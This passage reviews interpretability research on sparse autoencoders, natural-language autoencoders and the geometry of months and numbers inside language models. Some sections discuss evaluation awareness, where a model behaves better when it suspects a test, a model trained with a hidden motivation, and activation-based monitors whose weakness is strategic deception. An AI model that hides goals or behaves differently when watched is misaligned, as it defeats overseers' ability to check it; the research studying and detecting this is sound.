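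The features suggest why random networks do so well. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "papers", and its label described academic, legal and printed papers. As with the random copies of BERT, the layers still carry information about which word is present, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word even if the network has learned nothing. Other labels were poor. One described people or entities with authority over something, but its feature responded to "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville".

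Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, but not in random ones. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels. Training had therefore produced more abstract features, but the average label score did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

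The result may also be specific to language. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because meaningful concepts often appear as rare words, whereas useful chess concepts, such as forks, need not be rare.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

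Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. They tested three baselines:

- With random directions, W_dec stays at its random starting values, and the autoencoder learns only when to use each direction.
- With random triggers, W_enc stays random, so chance largely determines which text activates each feature.
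- With nearly random directions, each column of W_dec can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

They compared these baselines with ordinary autoencoders on several tests. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation. The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a positive review, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, researchers swap selected features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model says Paris is in Japan but still says that people there speak French. These are the results for one popular design in the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

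| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random triggers | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The ordinary autoencoder's labels scored 0.90 on average, and those of the autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.88. Guessing would score 0.5. With random triggers, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

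That conclusion is sound for label scores, but the claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. The claim relies on picking the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did best on all of them. Across three layers in two models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

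The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5. Each score is the average of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, and an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above this baseline, and the one with random directions scored only 0.05 above it. In a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about what an edit that did nothing would score, so a tie there is no evidence that random features edit facts well.

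The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and also reach 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A constrained direction can therefore carry a lot of learned information, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has practically no chance of closely matching a given true feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a new feature. With that limit, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

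Korznikov and colleagues make a stronger case with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of features. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, at least when features are this crowded and occur independently.

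A high label score shows that someone who reads the label can predict fairly well which text activates the feature. It doesn't show that the feature came from training, that the model uses it or that it is one of the model's own units. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, another case of non-identifiability. Comparing a feature with those from a random network can show whether the feature depends on training. Researchers have to predict the effect of removing or changing a feature to show what the model uses it for.

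### Do the features help with a real task?

If an autoencoder finds the features a model really uses, and one of them represents harmful requests, then a detector that relies on this feature should keep working on new kinds of request, while an ordinary probe might have learned coincidences in its training examples. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested a version of this idea on probing tasks with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or unfamiliar test examples. Autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual data sets but had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

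Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. Ordinary probes were better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful requests, including unfamiliar ones, and the team lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found the same year that even simple baselines outperformed autoencoders at steering.

These results are evidence against the idea that the features are generally better units for controlling or monitoring a model, but weaker evidence against using autoencoders for discovery. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder might reveal something unexpected. But here too there is an alternative, the model's own neurons, which need no further training. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They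 also used neurons to help show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem only to hide it.

The DeepMind team made a broader turn to pragmatic interpretability in December. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now chooses safety problems on which it has a comparative advantage. Nanda, who leads the team, was influenced in part by Anthropic's work on whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters because a model that has it may behave better in a safety test than in ordinary use.

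### Translating activations into text

Evaluation awareness is also one of the main uses of a newer tool that describes an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study:

1. The verbaliser takes in an activation h and writes a short description of it.
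2. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible.

In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variance. As with sparse autoencoders, the measure of error doesn't reward readable or true descriptions. The verbaliser writes readable English because it is first trained on Claude's summaries of the text that came before each activation, and a penalty then keeps it close to that style.

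Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test where Claude could delete important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions can also be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text.

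Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction can show which activation a description refers to, but not whether the description correctly explains what the activation does. Their example is a description with two parts: a link between the activation and apologetic words such as "sorry", and a claim that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first part may be all that the reconstructor needs, so the reconstruction might be just as good if the second part were replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. A check on an explanation must be able to refute it, and reconstruction can't refute a false claim about purpose when the description still makes the activation easy to identify.

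An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports this argument. They removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did the most damage, but removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld infer that claims help reconstruction by being close to the right topic, and that true claims help most only because they are usually closest. The trends were noisy, and the experiment did not test claims about what the model was thinking.

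There was also evidence for the descriptions besides reconstruction. When Claude was about to finish a rhyme, it planned to end with "rabbit", according to one description. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference to steer the model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The steering could have failed, so it was a real test of whether the activation affects the choice of rhyme. In another case, Claude sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples.

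It is harder to check a claim about what a model believes. The measured awareness rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered Claude towards or away from it and when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation for "this prompt looks artificial" would probably respond in the same way. A simpler possibility is that the verbaliser adds the suspicion itself. It is a capable language model that learned from summaries of the preceding text, so it might recognise a benchmark problem from information about the prompt. One useful baseline is to give another copy of the model only the prompt and ask it what Claude was probably thinking. If its guesses mentioned a test equally often, the 26% figure would not be evidence of a hidden belief.

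An experiment with a known answer avoids some of these problems. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor then tried to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The descriptions therefore contained useful information about it. But even with them the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, so finding nothing would be poor evidence that a model has no hidden motivation.

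### From explanations to monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its strategy. Its long-term aim was to break networks into parts and fully explain how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

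A monitor can be useful even if its descriptions are poor explanations, because it only has to flag bad behaviour more often than good. Its error rates therefore matter more than whether its descriptions are true. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve hidden misbehaviour, and that a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would catch 90 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. Someone would have to investigate each alarm by other means before treating its description as a finding about the model. Šekrst and Geld warn that such checks are hardest for strategic deception and hidden goals, because a model in ordinary use has no planted motivation to compare the description with.

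## Circles and helices: the shape of months and numbers inside language models

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a sum of separate features, but language models often use curves to represent properties that vary continuously or in a cycle. A model's activations for the twelve months, plotted along the two directions in which they vary most, form a circle in calendar order. Joshua Engels and colleagues described such circles for months and weekdays in 2024. Historical years lie on an open curve, and whole numbers lie on a kind of helix, like a coiled spring.

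A picture can show that a model arranges months in a circle or numbers in a helix. It takes other evidence to show why training produces the shape, or whether the model uses it to reason about dates or add numbers. Because the shapes are so neat, readers can easily mistake them for explanations of how the model does these tasks.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine terms, which are a itself and

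cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair goes around a circle once every T numbers, while the number a moves along a line. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position because they end in the same digit, but they have different positions on the line. When Kantamneni and Tegmark broke GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 into waves, periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They added a period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

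They then used activation patching to check that the helix keeps the information GPT-J needs. They gave the model a sum, replaced the activation for its first number with a stand-in for a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new right answer:

| What they patched in | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the new number | 8.34 |
| The helix's version of it | 7.21 |
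| Its nine leading principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's nine terms aren't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. But on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the principal components worked better than the helix. The helix is therefore real and carries most of the information GPT-J needs for addition, but it leaves out other information the model represents about numbers.

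### Why months form a circle

The most precise explanation of where these shapes come from is by Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start with word embedding models, which give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words i and j, let

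M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word. M_ij is zero if the pair occurs as often as chance would predict. Training arranges the words so that the overlap between two embeddings approximates M_ij.

The theory assumes that for months, M_ij depends only on the interval between months i and j. January and March should then have the same value as June and August, which is roughly true in Wikipedia. Under this assumption, each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place, so the matrix is circulant.

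The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This matrix has four:

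| Pattern (spring, summer, autumn, winter) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 (a cosine) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 (a sine) | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 |

The embeddings vary most along the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. The constant pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't affect the shape. The cosine and sine put spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle. The last pattern adds a slight zigzag out of the plane. Twelve months give twelve points on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples.

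The circle depends on the numbers in the matrix. If opposite seasons had the value 0.4 and neighbouring ones 0, the zigzag would have an eigenvalue of 1.4 and the cosine and sine would each have only 0.6, so the main direction would group spring with autumn and summer with winter. The account therefore rules out some shapes, and researchers can measure the matrix from text before they look at any embeddings.

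Karkada and colleagues did this with English Wikipedia. They estimated from the text how fast M falls as the interval grows, then compared the predicted shapes with word embeddings and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Years don't form a cycle, so the theory predicts waves that don't fit a whole number of times into the span of years. Plotting one wave against another should give particular looping curves, and the embeddings for years followed them. The measured curves had kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that those years don't pair with other years in the usual way. The theory predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves correctly, but usually not their absolute sizes.

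They also predicted how accurately a linear probe could read the year. A probe can build an approximately straight line by adding up waves, and each faster wave makes the line more precise. Doubling the number of directions the probe uses should roughly halve its squared error, and the measured error fell at about that rate. So the success of a linear probe doesn't show that years lie on a straight line.

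In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues removed the evidence that seemed to matter most by changing the Wikipedia statistics so that months appeared near each other only as often as expected by chance. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, this affected only 144 of the 625 million entries in the matrix of word pairs. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because other words carry the same information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The number words are a good null model because they show that adding words to the calculation doesn't produce a circle by itself.

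The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the evidence from Gemma is only a match between shapes. Karkada and colleagues altered the statistics for word embeddings but not for a language model. In the word embeddings, "May" lies away from the circle because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when choosing the directions to plot. In Gemma, this distortion disappears over successive layers when the prompt is "The month of the year is May", which the theory doesn't explain.

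A word embedding model only stores a list of numbers for each word. It can't calculate which month comes six months after August, but its lists for the months still form a circle. Finding the same circle in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model uses it to calculate.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers the question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not turn August halfway round the circle, although that would also give the answer.

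Feucht and colleagues searched the activations at the end of the prompt for a few directions whose values they could swap between prompts. For example, swapping the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. These swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, so the model seems to combine the month and the interval there. But they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

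Patching between different tasks gave stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations along these directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Activations copied from month questions into addition problems made it give the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, as addition predicts. Rotation around a circle of twelve months would not distinguish them, because both land on September. The directions for each task had been found separately, so the transfer could easily have failed.

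This account also explains some of the model's mistakes. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching showed that in many of these cases it had correctly calculated 30 and then failed to convert it to June. The model does represent the months in a circle, but it does this calculation elsewhere.

### The clock and the bag of heuristics

If Llama answers questions about months by adding numbers, we still need to explain how it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a version of the Clock, an algorithm that small networks use to add numbers by adding angles. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert this into an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models use a "bag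 of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely.

| | Clock | Bag of heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-J | Llama3-8B |
| Other models | Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Arithmetic | Mostly addition | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division |
| Important neurons | 4,587, about 1% of the model | 3,200 for each operation |
| What these neurons do | Read waves in a, b and a + b | Detect patterns such as "the first number is even" |

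One neuron in this bag of rules responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, the range includes the right answer, 158, and neurons that follow other rules narrow the choice. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one rule. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. When the model made mistakes, more neurons than usual had rules that fit the problem, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

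These ablations show that the neurons matter, but the Clock account predicts much the same result. The rule "the sum is even" can be written as a wave with a period of 2. For "the sum ends in 3", a neuron could add three waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that all peak at 3. Their total is 3 for numbers ending in 3 and at most 0.5 for all others, so a neuron with a threshold between these values would activate only for numbers ending in 3. A neuron can therefore follow a simple rule and also read from the helix.

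The evidence for the Clock has a similar weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each neuron's input with a formula of waves and straight-line terms that has 27 adjustable numbers. These formulas preserved about 75% of the real neurons' performance, but they could also fit many of the patterns in the bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b, and the Pizza or another algorithm could also produce a helix for a + b. They found that this helix had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

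The accounts do conflict over whether the rules work independently or depend on a shared representation of the sum. Feucht and colleagues found evidence for a shared representation in Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, help with addition in every task they tried. These neurons fall into groups that each write a wave with a different period. This looks like a small set of rules that together produce something like a helix, so both accounts could be partly right. In that case, "bag" would be misleading because the rules have an order, and "Clock" would still imply more than anyone has shown about how the waves combine.

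A better test would change only the waves for the sum, just after the model computes them. Suppose researchers replace the waves for 158 with those for 98. If later neurons get the sum from these waves, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 should switch off and the model should answer 98. If each rule instead uses the original numbers directly, most of the rules should keep favouring 158. Changes of the same size in random directions would be the matched null. To tell the Clock from the Pizza, researchers could check whether the waves for the sum get weaker for particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza predicts.

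Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test, changing the waves at layer 18 to match a different sum. The answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours changed accordingly. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size. They took this as a sign that the waves alone may not control what happens later.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, gives better evidence that a model computes with a shape. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, "tin" fits but "aluminum" followed by a full stop does not. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier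 lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve that needs about six dimensions. Ablating those dimensions greatly raised the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the count in the aluminum example with other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed as expected.

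They then found an attention head that operates on the curve. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying their activations by its weights and measuring how well the results line up. Before this multiplication, the directions for the current count and the line width are only weakly similar (a cosine of at most about 0.25). The head's weights rotate the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer did not align counts with widths in this way.

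This also gives a reason for the curve. If the count and the width were each a single number, their product would keep growing as the line got longer. Representing them on a curve allows the result to peak where the two nearly match. Several heads use different offsets because a single head would give similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left.

The line-break account describes the shape, the operation on it and the effect on the output, and the operation is visible in the weights. The account of addition still lacks the operation. Gurnee and colleagues also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions, but they replaced the count in only one prompt. Claude's weights are not public, but they report that even tiny models can learn to break lines, so outsiders could look for the same rotation in an open model.

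### Steering along the curve

Adding a fixed direction to the activation may be a poor way to change a property that lies on a curve. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day of the week. The shorter path round the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

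Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer, and another through the model's normal output probabilities. Along the curved path, probability moved smoothly from one day to the next. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. The scores below measure how far the outputs strayed from normal ones:

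| Property | Score, curved path | Score, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the curve passes through or near the average activations for real answers, which should produce fairly normal outputs. Joining the same averages with short straight lines might work nearly as well, so it would be a useful baseline for testing whether the smooth curve matters.

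Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which was harder to pass. They chose a path through normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

These experiments changed layer 28 of 32, well after the layer where Feucht and colleagues found the addition. They show that the final layers convert a position on the circle into an answer, but not that the model used the circle to find that position.

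Steering along a straight line can also have unintended effects. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. As the mean goes from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the activations trace a curve. Steering along a straight line from 300 towards 700 moved the predicted mean to 500 at the halfway point, but made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100. The demonstration is clean because the right answer is known, but Sarfati and colleagues tested only numerical prompts.

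### Activations that no input produces

The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is an example of a general problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that even patching with values from real inputs can create activations that the model never reaches by itself. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around zero, and two inputs give (r, 0) and (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the first input and the second coordinate from the second gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that some combination will fall outside for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

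They also found that three common methods moved activations further from their natural range than ordinary variation would: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and searching for directions to swap, as Feucht and colleagues did.

Leaving the natural range doesn't change the output if later layers don't respond to the direction of the change. But the change can activate a dormant pathway, as in the dispute over editing facts, or alter the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody tested. Whether this is harmful depends on what the researcher claims.

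To partly fix this, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones while they search for directions to swap. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the problem without making the swaps less accurate. On artificial tasks, a version of it also made the swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs.

Of the evidence on months, steering with waves ten times their normal size is the most likely to have activated a dormant pathway. The patches between sums and months are more convincing because their values came from real prompts, although combining them with the rest of another prompt's activation could still produce an unnatural activation. Repeating those patches with the penalty would show whether the model still answers "February" when its activations stay close to natural ones.
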